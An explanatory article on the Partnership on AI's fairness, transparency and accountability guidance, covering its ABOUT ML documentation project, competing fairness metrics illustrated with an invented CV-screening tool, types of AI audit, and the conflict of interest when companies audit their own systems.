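# The Partnership on AI's fairness, transparency and accountability guidelines, and the conflict of interest when AI companies audit themselves

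## What is the Partnership on AI, and what does it mean to audit an AI system?

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit membership organization that publishes voluntary guidance on how to build, document, test and disclose AI systems. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and its members now also include civil liberties groups, universities, broadcasters and UN agencies. An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI system, or of how its developers built it, against stated criteria. Auditors can take these criteria from PAI's guidance, and the company that builds a system is often the one that audits it.

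Self-auditing raises the question of whether people can believe a company's audit of its own system, or trust PAI's norms for such audits when the company helps fund PAI.

### Founding and membership

Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI (PAI) on 28 September 2016. PAI's anniversary timeline, *Progress Through Partnership*, lists those five companies as founders, while its older *Frequently Asked Questions* page lists six, including Apple. Apple took a board seat in January 2017, which probably explains the difference. Six directors from outside industry joined the board that year.

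Advocacy groups joined early. Axios reported that three groups working on digital rights or privacy had joined: the Future of Privacy Forum, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. PAI had more than 50 members within a few years and 126 by 2024. Its partner page listed 142 in June 2026, and a month later the Partnership on AI (2026) reported "more than 150".

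The Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as members, but not Anthropic or xAI. The members also include companies that mainly use AI (JPMorganChase, Mastercard, IKEA) and firms that sell AI testing and governance services, such as Credo AI and Resaro. The American Civil Liberties Union, the BBC, UNICEF, the Alan Turing Institute and the Korea AI Safety Institute are members too. Corporate contributions and foundation grants fund PAI's work.

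### The fairness, transparency and accountability programme

The phrase "fairness, transparency and accountability guidelines" fits a strand of work that PAI has pursued under several names, though no PAI document has that title. When the research institute Data & Society (2017) joined in May 2017, "Fair, Transparent and Accountable AI" was already one of PAI's seven themes. A working group of 70 people from companies, universities and civil society followed, with co-chairs from DeepMind and Princeton. According to the Partnership on AI's *“Fair, Transparent, and Accountable AI” Working Group launches in London*, the group's tasks included exploring what the three words mean for AI and producing a practical toolkit for developers.

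The working group's subject then became a research programme. The Partnership on AI's *Fairness, Transparency, and Accountability* divides it into four workstreams: documentation, criminal justice, fairness and the law, and demographic data. These are the main outputs, along with later guidance that carries on the same subjects under other headings:

- April 2019: a report on algorithmic risk assessment tools in US criminal justice.
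- April 2019: ABOUT ML, a project on what developers should write down about a machine-learning system, which the Partnership on AI (2019) announced on 25 April.
- 2020: *Algorithmic Risk Assessment and COVID-19*, a case against using PATTERN, a tool that scores US federal prisoners' risk of reoffending.
- November 2020: *What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand* (2020), a study of the obstacles to obtaining demographic data for bias tests.
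- 2021: the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Reference Document* (2021), the documentation project's main text.
- 2021: *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences*, on the risks and benefits of collecting demographic data.
- 2022: three ABOUT ML pilots, with the UN's humanitarian office and the companies Intuit and Biologit.
- 2023: *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, for companies that release large general-purpose models.
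- September 2024: guidelines on consulting the people whom an AI system affects, which the Partnership on AI introduced as a guide to "participatory and inclusive AI".
- January 2025: the Partnership on AI's *Participatory and Inclusive Demographic Data Guidelines* (2025), on gathering and using such data in fairness tests.
- March 2026: *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* and *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, two papers on outside checks of AI systems.
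- 2026: a progress report on what 13 model providers disclose about their models' impacts, as described in AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026).

The Partnership on AI (PAI) appears to have dropped fairness, transparency and accountability as a named area of work but kept parts of its subject matter, above all disclosure and outside checking. The programme's page is still online, but the latest work described there is from 2020. In September 2026 PAI did not include the programme among its research areas, which it listed as human connection, labour and the economy, AI safety, enterprise AI and public policy, along with philanthropy and a European committee. ABOUT ML was not among the six resources featured on PAI's home page in August.

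### What membership requires

PAI's published terms do not oblige a member to follow any of this guidance. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, an organisation applies to join, the board approves the application, and a company then makes an annual charitable contribution. PAI's *Our Partners* lists "adopting PAI recommendations" as one of several ways to take part, alongside attending meetings and joining steering committees.

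The Partnership on AI's *Tenets*, an older text, is the closest thing to a pledge. It lists eight broad aims that members "endeavor to uphold", including that people should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate. It sets out no procedure for checking whether members have kept to these aims, and no penalty for those that have not.

PAI's list of its own milestones also suggests that members do not have to follow its guidance, since it counts adoption of that guidance as an achievement. In 2022 Google DeepMind adopted PAI's recommendations on sourcing data enrichment, the human work of labelling and preparing data. In 2024 sixteen organisations reported on how they had applied its framework for AI-generated media. Helping to write guidance does not commit a company to it either. Staff of Apple and Google DeepMind sat on the working group for the demographic data guidelines,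 but PAI warns readers not to take the result "as representing views from individual contributors or organizations".

In July 2026 PAI announced a public tracker where organisations can record what they are doing about responsible AI. PAI has invited them to contribute but cannot require them to. Rebecca Finlay, PAI's chief executive, said at the launch that the field has principles but lacks "proof".

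PAI's texts are therefore guidelines, not technical standards or laws. Suppose a company sells a CV-screening tool, which reads job applications and recommends candidates for an employer to interview. A guideline might advise the company to compare the tool's results for men and women, and the company can follow that advice fully, partly or not at all. A technical standard sets requirements specific enough for someone to check whether the company meets them, and a recognised standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, agrees on those requirements. Standards are also voluntary unless a contract or a law requires compliance. A law binds the company whether it agrees or not, and a regulator or court can punish a breach.

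Ideas from one of the three can end up in another. PAI contributed to drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary text that developers can use to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. The White House cited ABOUT ML in its non-binding 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights. So it matters who writes a guideline, even if following it is voluntary.

### Fairness, transparency and accountability in PAI's texts

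PAI borrows a very wide definition of transparency. Its *ABOUT ML ‘How We Define’* defines it as all "efforts to increase explainability, interpretability or other acts of communication and disclosure". If a company publishes one page about its CV tool, that counts as transparency under this definition, whatever the page contains.

The same glossary defines accountability as "the answerability of actors for outcomes", together with tracing and verifying what a system did and who takes responsibility for it. The definition does not specify whom the actors answer to. In the 2021 reference document, the Partnership on AI put internal accountability first. A company would begin by using documentation to oversee itself, which the Partnership reasoned would motivate it to build the processes needed for wider disclosure.

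Fairness has no single definition in PAI's texts. An early description of the theme, in the Partnership on AI's *About Us*, concerns hidden assumptions and biases in data, which systems built from that data then repeat. The demographic data guidelines of 2025 are more precise, with a glossary of rival definitions. Three of them give rise to fairness metrics, numbers that compare a system's results across groups of people:

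- Demographic parity: each group has the same probability of a favourable outcome.
- Equalized odds: each group has the same true positive rate (here, the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists) and the same false positive rate (the share of unqualified applicants whom it shortlists).
- Predictive parity: the tool's precision (the share of shortlisted applicants who are in fact qualified) is the same for each group.

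These can give different results for the same tool. Suppose the CV tool shortlists 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones in each of two groups, and the groups contain different numbers of qualified people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 10 | 16 |
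| Share of all applicants shortlisted | 50% | 32% |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 80% | 50% |

The tool satisfies equalized odds exactly but fails demographic parity (50% against 32%) and predictive parity (80% against 50%). PAI's glossary also says that under equalized odds people from different groups are "equally likely to get a positive or negative outcome", but as the table shows, that is true only for equally qualified applicants. A company that chooses its own definition could therefore truthfully report that this tool is fair, even though a critic using another definition could truthfully disagree.

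### Three kinds of audit

An audit needs criteria, which can come from a law, a standard, an ethical principle or a guideline. The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Foundational Resource*, for example, points external auditors to a list of questions for judging whether developers have documented a system well. Audits also differ in what they cover. An auditor of the CV tool might examine the model that scores applications, the product as an employer uses it, or the way the company decides what to release.

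The most important factor here is who does the auditing. In an internal (first-party) audit, the company's own employees run the tool on test CVs and compare the results. They may be able to see the code, the training data and the complaints, but their employer also sells the tool.

In a hired (second-party) audit, the company being audited chooses and pays an outside firm, and the two agree on what the firm will examine.

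In an independent (third-party) audit, the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor. A university group might test a hiring tool by submitting pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and counting how often the tool treats the two differently. A regulator could run the same test and might also have the legal power to demand the company's records.

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, treats independence as the main issue in choosing between internal and external auditors, because a conflict of interest may compromise the quality of an audit's findings. On this view, an internal audit is useful for accountability only to the extent that the unit conducting it has power and independence within the company. When the product team checks its own work, Diakopoulos would rather call this an "evaluation" or "assurance".

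However, independent auditors tend to have less access. Outsiders can often test a released tool by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs, which Diakopoulos describes as the minimum an audit needs. To examine the tool before release, they need an invitation from the company or a law that gives them access. Even a good audit only produces information, and somebody else has to act on it.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) uses "assurance" more broadly than Diakopoulos does. PAI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* defines it as the process of measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, so every kind of audit is a form of assurance. Firms working for a fee or independent researchers from universities and civil society may carry it out. PAI wants policymakers to recognise both internal and external assurance.

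Many sources also use "third-party" for hired auditors. In the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), third-party providers are outside firms that sell their services to the companies they assess. By November 2024, DSIT had counted an estimated 161 UK-based firms in this market. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) defines the term even more loosely, requiring only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include a colleague from another department. So if the CV company announces that its tool has passed a third-party audit, a job applicant still does not know who picked the auditor, who paid, or even whether the auditor works for the company.

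## What do the guidelines ask developers to document, and do developers do it?

PAI's main guidance on documentation is ABOUT ML, short for Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine Learning Lifecycles. Developers who follow it record why they built a system, what data went into it, how they tested it and who maintains it after release. The large AI companies publish such documents, but most leave out much of what PAI asks for, and they disclose least about training data and computing.

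The Partnership on AI's *Project Overview* presents ABOUT ML as "an adaptive resource" rather than "a rigid list of requirements", because when the project began there was no consensus on which documentation practices work best or what developers should disclose.

*Annotation and Benchmarking on Understanding and Transparency of Machine learning Lifecycles*, a 2019 draft from the Partnership on AI (PAI), sets out an eight-phase plan to find out what works. PAI would read the research, learn what companies already do, and use both to design pilots. It would then run the pilots, collect data and revise. Once a practice had enough evidence, PAI would call it a best practice and try to make it an industry norm. A steering committee of about 30 people from member organisations would approve each version by "rough consensus", a procedure borrowed from the bodies that write internet standards.

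### Questions for each stage

The Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML Process Guide* sorts its questions into four phases: design and setup, development, deployment, and observation and maintenance. Most of the questions come from academic papers. In the second chapter of the 2019 draft, the Partnership on AI explained what can go wrong if nobody writes the answers down.

During design, PAI wants the team to decide which risks would be serious enough to halt the project, and to record what the system is for, who should use it and which uses it does not suit. The danger is that someone will use the system for a task it was not designed or tested for. For example, an employer might run the CV-screening tool over its existing staff to decide whom to dismiss. A statement of intended uses cannot prevent that, but an employee or a trade union can cite it when challenging the employer.

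The longest list of questions concerns data: who created the dataset and how they chose the sample, who paid for it, whether the people in it consented, and whether their consent limits what others may do with it. PAI uses arrest records as an example of how data can cause harm. Police arrest people from some minority communities disproportionately often, so the records over-represent those communities even where their crime rates are similar to everyone else's. A model trained on such records can overestimate crime in those communities. The CV tool has the same weakness if it learns from employers' past decisions.

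Cleaning the data can introduce further errors, so developers should note which entries they removed, who labelled the rest, and what instructions the labellers had. If the only recorded values for sex are male and female, nobody can later check how the system treats non-binary people. Labels can also mislead people who reuse the data. PAI gives the example of photographs sorted by facial expression, such as smiling or frowning, which would be a poor basis for a system that claims to detect moods.

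For training, the developer records the type of algorithm and the data. The Partnership on AI's *Suggested Documentation Sections for Models* adds what the model was optimised for, how long training took, how much computing it needed, and the risks of overfitting, where a model matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new cases. This record helps with debugging. If a model gets 94% of cases right in training and 87% in testing, someone who knows the original settings can work out whether they caused the drop. The choice of what to optimise also affects the people the system judges, because the wrong objective can have unintended consequences. For example, a CV tool trained to predict whom recruiters will invite to interview will also learn the recruiters' prejudices.

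PAI accepts in its guide that a developer may be unable to provide the training data in practice. In that case, the developer should at least provide a summary, such as "details of the distribution over various factors".

The guidelines ask developers to record, before release, which datasets they used for testing, how they tested, the results and any known biases. PAI recommends breaking the results down by group, because a good overall figure can hide a much higher false positive rate for some groups. ABOUT ML leaves the choice of fairness metric to the developer. The Partnership on AI's *Literature Review* recommends choosing evaluation criteria before choosing a model architecture, since otherwise the architecture may bias the criteria.

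At deployment, PAI asks how well the system should perform on data unlike the data it learned from, and whether anyone has checked that it can withstand deliberate attacks. Some documentation errors appear only when developers combine several components. For example, one team might write that the system keeps no logs, unaware that another team's component earlier in the chain keeps them, which would make the published document false.

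Maintenance questions cover who is responsible for updating the dataset, what triggers an update, whether there is a list of known mistakes, and when the dataset expires. Stale data can harm people. For example, the law may require the deletion of a person's old criminal record, but the record can stay in a dataset that nobody maintains and keep influencing decisions about that person.

Many of these questions, such as "Was the service checked for robustness against adversarial attacks?", can be answered with a plain yes or no. There are no pass marks, so a company that tested nothing can complete the documentation correctly by saying so. Customers can learn something useful even from a "no", but only if they can see the answer and it is true.

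### Documentation as a process

PAI's central claim about documentation is that it is both an artifact and a process. The artifact is the finished document, which PAI compares to a nutrition label. The process is the steps people follow to produce it. PAI considers the process valuable in itself because it makes a team think about ethical consequences at each stage. The process also gives employees a chance to object before the system is finished.

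PAI therefore wants much of the work done "before a single line of code is written". It compares this to clinical trials, where researchers settle the protocol and the statistical plan before they enrol the first patient. The team first answers the questions to record what it intends to build, then returns to them later to record what it built. If the team waits until the end, some information may be "irretrievably lost". PAI also recommends a premortem, a meeting in which the team imagines what might go wrong and plans for it. At every stage, the team should consult the people the system will affect and write down what it did with their comments.

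PAI emphasises the thinking behind documentation partly to prevent bad documents. It warns that a company could hide a crucial fact among many trivial ones, or write disclosures that are as unreadable as terms of service and protect only the company. A team that treats the document as a by-product of careful thought has less reason to do either.

It is less certain whether the process makes people think. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, cite earlier research in which datasheets helped engineers recognise ethical problems in training data. Their own interviews with 24 practitioners, conducted for PAI, were less encouraging. A policy manager at a large technology company said that teams struggled to see why the questions on a model card were relevant to their work. Another interviewee, who led documentation at a large company,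 said that practitioners get "very little benefit" from the cards. The interviewees' jobs involved documentation, and Chang and Custis recruited them partly through their own contacts, so other practitioners may be even less enthusiastic.

Even if developers were enthusiastic about documentation, outsiders would still see only the finished document, not the process inside the company that produced it. A job applicant who reads the CV tool's documentation cannot tell whether developers debated it for months or filled it in the afternoon before release.

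### Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets

ABOUT ML did not invent its questions. Most of them come from three earlier formats, which differ mainly in what they describe.

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modeled on the sheets that list every electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet covers the dataset's motivation, composition, collection process and recommended uses, according to the abstract of their paper, reproduced by We Count, a Canadian project on inclusive AI. *Standardizing Dataset Documentation to Improve Machine Learning Outcomes*, a reprinted part of the paper, warns against automating the work, because its purpose is to make dataset creators reflect on what they are doing.

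Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. A model card describes what a trained model is for, how its developers tested it, and how well it performs for different groups of people. The developers report results for groups defined by one characteristic ("unitary" results) and by combinations of characteristics ("intersectional" results).

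Here is a short model card for the CV tool. Every entry and number in it is invented.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model details | Version 2.1, March 2026. Scores each application from 0 to 100. Built by the company's recruitment software team |
| Intended use | Suggesting a shortlist for office jobs; a recruiter reads every application before rejecting it |
| Unsuitable uses | Automatic rejection, promotion, dismissal, CVs in languages other than English |
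| Training data | 240,000 past applications to 60 employers, labelled by whether the employer offered an interview |
| Evaluation data | 4,000 newer applications, half of them from qualified applicants, as judged by two recruiters |
| Decision threshold | The tool shortlists applications that score 60 or more |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted, by sex | Women 80%, men 80% |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted, by age | Under 40: 80%, 40 and over: 80% |
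| Qualified applicants shortlisted, by sex and age | Women under 40: 90%, women 40 and over: 70%, men under 40: 70%, men 40 and over: 90% |
| Ethical considerations | Past interview decisions may reflect employers' biases |
| Maintenance | Retest every six months; the product manager is responsible |

These figures are consistent if the evaluation data contains 500 qualified applicants in each of the four combinations. Someone who read only the rows for sex and for age would conclude that the tool treats everyone alike, but a qualified woman of 40 or over is much less likely to be shortlisted than a qualified man of the same age. A company could leave out the combined row without publishing anything false.

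FactSheets, which IBM researchers proposed in 2018, describe a whole AI service and draw on every phase of its life. Several people each document the part they worked on, and the content can vary with the audience. The original paper's subtitle calls them "supplier's declarations of conformity", a product safety term for a manufacturer's own statement that its goods meet the requirements. The term fits all three formats because the makers fill in the forms themselves.

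PAI has not merged these formats. Its *Compiled List of Documentation Questions* sets out each format's published questions separately and describes a single combined list as something the project "may" attempt. People who designed the formats have also helped PAI test them. All six members of the expert group that advised on its first pilot had co-written one of these three formats or a fourth, the dataset nutrition label.

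### Guidance for foundation models

ABOUT ML suits systems with a specific purpose. A foundation model is a large model, trained on a great deal of data, that can power many applications, including chatbots, search engines and CV-screening tools. Its developer cannot briefly state its intended use, and other companies may build most of the products that people encounter.

PAI launched its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* in London in 2023. McKay reported in *Partnership on AI Releases Initial Guidance for Safe AI Model Deployment* that the public could comment on it until 15 January 2024. The recommendations depend on how capable a model is and how the company releases it. One tailored version, the Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024), covers frontier models (the most capable ones) that a company builds into its own products without releasing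 them publicly. Another covers frontier models with restricted access. For general-purpose models that anyone can download, PAI emphasises governance shared among the companies that build on the model, since the original developer no longer controls it.

In these frontier versions, the first practice is for developers to scan for new risks by running evaluations and experiments to find early signs of harm to society, malicious use or "dangerous capabilities". ABOUT ML asks for documents such as datasheets, which record decisions already made, but here PAI asks developers to look for problems that nobody has yet described.

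PAI then turned to what happens after release in *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a 2025 progress report by Tanjaya and Pratt. They write that web pages related to ChatGPT had 3.7 billion views in January 2025, but people were "just beginning to understand" how foundation models affect society. The report recommends four practices, including sharing information about usage, enabling research on a model's effects on society, and reporting incidents and breaches of policy. Usage information could include how much people use a model in each country or industry, what they use it for, and which other products depend on it, none of which could appear in a model card written on the day of release.

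### Three pilots of ABOUT ML

The first pilot was with Biologit, an Irish start-up whose software collects drug safety information from medical journals. The Partnership on AI's *Improving Documentation in Practice* reports that Biologit had already written an extensive set of documents with the help of ABOUT ML. The team had followed the guidelines "meticulously" but still had many questions about what it was documenting, why and for whom. Workshops with the Partnership helped it answer them, and Biologit's chief technology officer, Bruno Ohana, said afterwards that the documents were becoming "more targeted and more relevant".

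The second pilot was with the Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the UN's humanitarian office. The centre runs a voluntary peer review of models that predict humanitarian crises. An organisation that has built such a model fills in a model card, and volunteer experts review the model's technical quality and ethics. The organisation does not have to act on their advice.

In the workshops for this pilot, participants mapped out the motives of everyone involved. According to the Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML in Practice* (2023), they saw a risk that organisations would leave unflattering facts off the model card. An organisation might also "idealize the process" to avoid bad publicity and attract funding. Part of the moderator's job was therefore to get the missing information, and to "pry if needed". The participants gave no example of an organisation doing either. Still, these were humanitarian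 projects with no product to sell, and the temptation must be stronger for a company whose revenue depends on the model.

The third pilot was with Intuit, a large financial software company. Intuit's team had trouble tracking down documents from its many model and data teams, and hoped to automate much of the work. That would save time, but datasheets are supposed to be valuable because writing them prompts reflection, which automation removes. PAI favours a compromise in which software helps with routine updates.

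*Documentation for Better Transparency* (Tanjaya, 2024) compared the three pilots. Keeping documents up to date was the only difficulty that participants often chose in every pilot. A member of Biologit's team said most documents appeared on an ad hoc basis or "often long after a release", the opposite of what ABOUT ML recommends. All three teams rated the time required as high and the financial cost as low or very low, though Tanjaya points out that staff time also costs the organisation money.

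These pilots help explain why documentation is hard, but they are weak evidence that it works. PAI chose organisations that already wanted to improve, and its data came from workshops, diaries and short surveys. In the UN pilot, three people answered the first survey and four the second, and only half of them thought their documentation helped them consider fairness and bias issues they had previously missed. When PAI asked whether the pilot had helped the organisation achieve its goals, one participant replied "Not yet". No outsider checked whether the documents became more accurate, and nobody measured whether the systems did less harm.

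PAI's eight-phase plan is therefore far from complete. Tanjaya draws lessons from the pilots but does not name any practice that became a "best practice" through them. PAI then moved on to documentation for foundation models.

### What the large developers publish

The best data on disclosure come from outside PAI. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have produced the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each developer by how many of 100 indicators it satisfies. One indicator is whether the developer discloses the wages it pays data labelers. The index measures how much a company reveals, so a company can score well by disclosing bad practices.

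| Edition | Companies | Average score | Change from the previous edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | First edition |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | Same indicators, more companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | New and stricter indicators; four companies scored for the first time |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported scores ranging from 12 to 54 in the index's first edition. Six months later, the average score in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) was 21 points higher. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that most of this gain had disappeared. Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training.

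The fall from 58 to 40 is hard to interpret because both the test and the set of companies changed. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators and made several others stricter. It also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and Midjourney and xAI got only 14 points each. These newcomers cannot account for the whole drop, because even if Alibaba and DeepSeek had scored zero, the nine companies from earlier editions would have averaged about 55, still below 58.

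Stricter indicators probably explain some of the rest, but they explain the largest falls less convincingly. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. IBM faced the same new indicators and scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. Stanford University (2025) notes that only IBM discloses enough for outside researchers to replicate its training data, and that IBM also gives auditors access to that data.

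IBM and Meta (then Facebook) both helped found PAI, so membership is a poor guide to how much a company discloses. A company's resources are not much of a guide either. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports for the index, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, but also the much smaller Writer and AI21 Labs. The Stanford team had to compile the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. All the models in that edition have since had successors, and the scores don't cover how well developers have documented the newer models.

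*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), a broader survey, suggests that companies also choose which subjects to cover. It examined 186 reports that developers published when they released models and 183 post-release evaluations. Tests of general capability were widespread, but coverage of bias, fairness, privacy, environmental impact and labour practices was uneven. Companies may favour capability tests because the scores help sell a model, while results on the other subjects mostly do not. Capability may also be easier to measure, and the counts alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

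PAI's own progress reports add evidence on what happens after release, but less of it is numerical. For the 2025 report, PAI consulted more than 30 people and organisations and counted over 70 examples of organisations collecting or publishing information about the impacts of foundation models. These examples show that the practice is possible, but not how common it is. The 2026 report is closer to a test because it examines named providers on the same four practices. According to AIhub, the researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports.

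The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* describes progress as "uneven". It also finds that companies increasingly share information privately, and that both voluntary commitments and recent laws focus on disclosure "behind closed doors". PAI argues that private disclosure cannot create the trust and accountability that public disclosure does. A regulator with confidential access might learn far more than any reader of a model card, but researchers, customers and the people a system affects would not see that information.

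### Why companies withhold information

Many teams do not think documentation is worth the time. Chang and Custis found that organisations rarely gave it priority unless a regulation or business requirement forced them to. One start-up founder called it a "luxury". Some engineers preferred technical projects because documentation did not count towards their performance reviews or promotion. PAI argues that documentation saves work later, and some interviewees agreed, saying it had helped them train new colleagues and trace errors. These are good reasons for a company to keep internal records, but not to publish them.

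Trade secrets are a reason to keep the records internal. Organisations told Chang and Custis that they closely guarded the workings of their models. In *Current Challenges of Implementing Documentation*, the Partnership on AI accepts that disclosure can give away valuable knowledge, but objects to companies using trade secrecy as a "blanket excuse" to hide facts of public interest. It proposes a detailed version for colleagues and a simpler one, with fewer sensitive details, for the public. Its *Preliminary Synthesized Documentation Suggestions* also suggests adjusting the length to the reader, since end users are more likely to read something short.

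This answers part of the objection. The CV company can report how often its tool shortlists qualified women without revealing how the tool works. Training data is harder to disclose, because how a company selects it may be what gives the company its advantage. IBM's score shows that a large company can disclose even this and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value documentation more than the users of a free chatbot do, so its competitors could reasonably doubt they would gain as much.

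The security objection is that a detailed description helps attackers. It can also help people game the system. If the CV company publishes its 60-point threshold and explains how the tool awards points, applicants will tailor their CVs to pass. PAI accepts that this is a real drawback but has only a partial answer, which is that the industry should work out which kinds of information are dangerous to reveal. Similarly, publishing the images that a medical system learned from would make the system more transparent but violate the patients' privacy. A datasheet that describes the images without reproducing them avoids most of that problem.

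PAI's 2019 draft repeatedly discusses the legal risks of documentation. Lawyers may worry that a list of unsuitable uses creates liability. A company that publishes a schedule for updates can miss it, and a full account of how it collected its data might reveal "questionable practices". PAI responds that documentation can also protect a company legally. If the CV company has stated that nobody should use its tool for dismissals, it is in a better position when an employer does so anyway. This argument is persuasive for a company that has behaved well, but one that obtained its data improperly is safer saying nothing. A voluntary system will therefore probably reveal least about the companies with the most to hide.

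Some developers have little to disclose because they never made a formal decision. PAI describes models that people adjust until the result "looks right", and considers these cases especially important to document because they can hide consequential choices.

Outside requirements would change these incentives, but only if they specified what a document must contain. The Partnership on AI compared eight policy frameworks and found that most called for documentation, but few gave much detail about its content or form. A company could meet such a requirement by providing very little information. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to address this with a public draft on how to document datasets and models. NIST will submit the draft to private standards bodies as a proposal for a voluntary standard.

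## How do the guidelines ask developers to test for fairness?

PAI asks developers to compare how a system treats different groups, to gather the data for this comparison with people's consent, and to involve those people in deciding what counts as fair. It does not tell developers which fairness metric to use. A system can pass on one metric and fail on another, and the company that picks the metric usually wants the system to pass.

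### Risk scores in US criminal courts

The most demanding text on fairness from the Partnership on AI (PAI) is its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, published on 26 April 2019 with a press release titled *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019). Risk assessment tools use facts about a defendant, such as criminal record and answers to a questionnaire, to score the chance that the defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Judges can use the score when deciding whom to jail before trial. PAI took up the subject because a California law, S.B. 10, would have made such tools compulsory there. Its staff wrote the report with contributions from 30 to 40 member organisations. Critics have since disputed PAI's motives, but the report's technical arguments can be assessed separately.

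The report sets ten minimum requirements, which PAI considered "largely unfulfilled".

| Requirement | PAI's reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict | Records show arrests, not crimes |
| 2. Developers must measure and reduce statistical bias | Leaving out race does not remove bias |
| 3. A score must not combine different predictions | Missing a court date and committing a crime have different causes and remedies |
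| 4. Users must be able to interpret predictions | Judges can misread a risk level |
| 5. Tools should show how certain they are | "60% risk" might mean 55–65% or 30–90% |
| 6. Users must attend training | People tend to trust machines too much, and clerks can enter data wrongly |
| 7. Policymakers must make the policy choices | The threshold for "high risk" determines how many people go to jail |
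| 8. Designs and training data must be open to researchers | Trade secrets should not shield a public decision from criticism |
| 9. Tools must keep records that defendants can use | Defendants need them to challenge a score |
| 10. Courts and governments must audit the tools in use | Crime, policing and judges' habits differ from place to place |

The first two requirements cover most of the ways a tool can become biased. Nobody has a complete record of who committed crimes, so developers train their tools on arrest records, which have the bias that ABOUT ML also warns about. For example, US police are much more likely to arrest Black people than white people for possessing marijuana, although both groups use it at similar rates.

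Removing race from the data doesn't solve the problem, because other variables carry some of the same information. Some tools use the number of a defendant's friends who have ever been arrested, which PAI considers a proxy for race. In PAI's car insurance example, people who often drive to parties drive at night and also have more accidents. If an insurer's model has data only on when people drive, the insurer will charge night-shift workers more, even though they aren't driving home from parties.

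Accurate scores can still mislead a judge. PAI cites a study of a tool with a five-point scale, where a judge might assume the top level means a risk above 80%. Only 35% of the defendants at that level missed their trial or were arrested again before it.

PAI concluded that courts should not detain anyone automatically because of a score, and that anyone facing detention should get a prompt individual hearing. It said that using scores to release more people automatically might be reasonable, since the US jails so many. An overwhelming majority of the experts PAI consulted agreed that current tools could not justify detention without a hearing, but they disagreed about whether better tools ever could.

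Four days later, Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that has helped introduce risk assessment tools, published its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). The philanthropy agreed with PAI's principles but defended "validated, evidence-based" assessments as an improvement on existing practice. If a backer of the tools can endorse the list, much depends on who decides whether a particular tool meets it.

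For courts, PAI did not leave that decision to the people who make or use the tool. Requirement 10 calls for regular published audits overseen by an independent outside body, whose members should include statisticians, judges, public defenders, and people who are or have been in prison. ABOUT ML, which PAI had announced a day earlier, later put companies' internal accountability first. There is good reason to be stricter with courts, because they can take away a person's liberty. But a CV tool that many employers use can also do serious harm, and PAI has no equivalent requirement for its maker.

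### Who belongs to which group?

To compare groups, a developer has to know who belongs to each. For the PAI study *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, McKane Andrus and three colleagues interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations who worked on bias or knew the rules on demographic data. Most were at technology companies, and almost all described access to this data as a significant barrier.

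Almost every company that collected its own data had data on age and gender. Few practitioners had data on race unless they worked in employment, healthcare or, occasionally, finance, so most did not try to test for racial bias. One interviewee who worked on social media said that at every assessment people ask, "Where's race?" Another admitted that their company prioritized gender because it was the one characteristic they could do something about.

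The interviewees gave several reasons for the gap. EU data protection law treats race as a special category of data. It does not ban collecting such data for bias tests, but many companies prefer to avoid the risk. Some interviewees feared bad publicity, since users who already distrust a company may wonder why it wants to know their race. Others had to justify the expense by showing that it would help the company meet its performance targets, and when they could not, the company sometimes dropped the work.

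Companies also have a legal reason not to look for discrimination. If a company finds it and has no plan to fix it, it has created evidence that a claimant could use in court, so not looking is safer. A company can therefore truthfully report that its internal audit found no racial bias, even if nobody had the data to detect it. Outside auditors do not necessarily solve this, because many of them also had to make recommendations without seeing the data.

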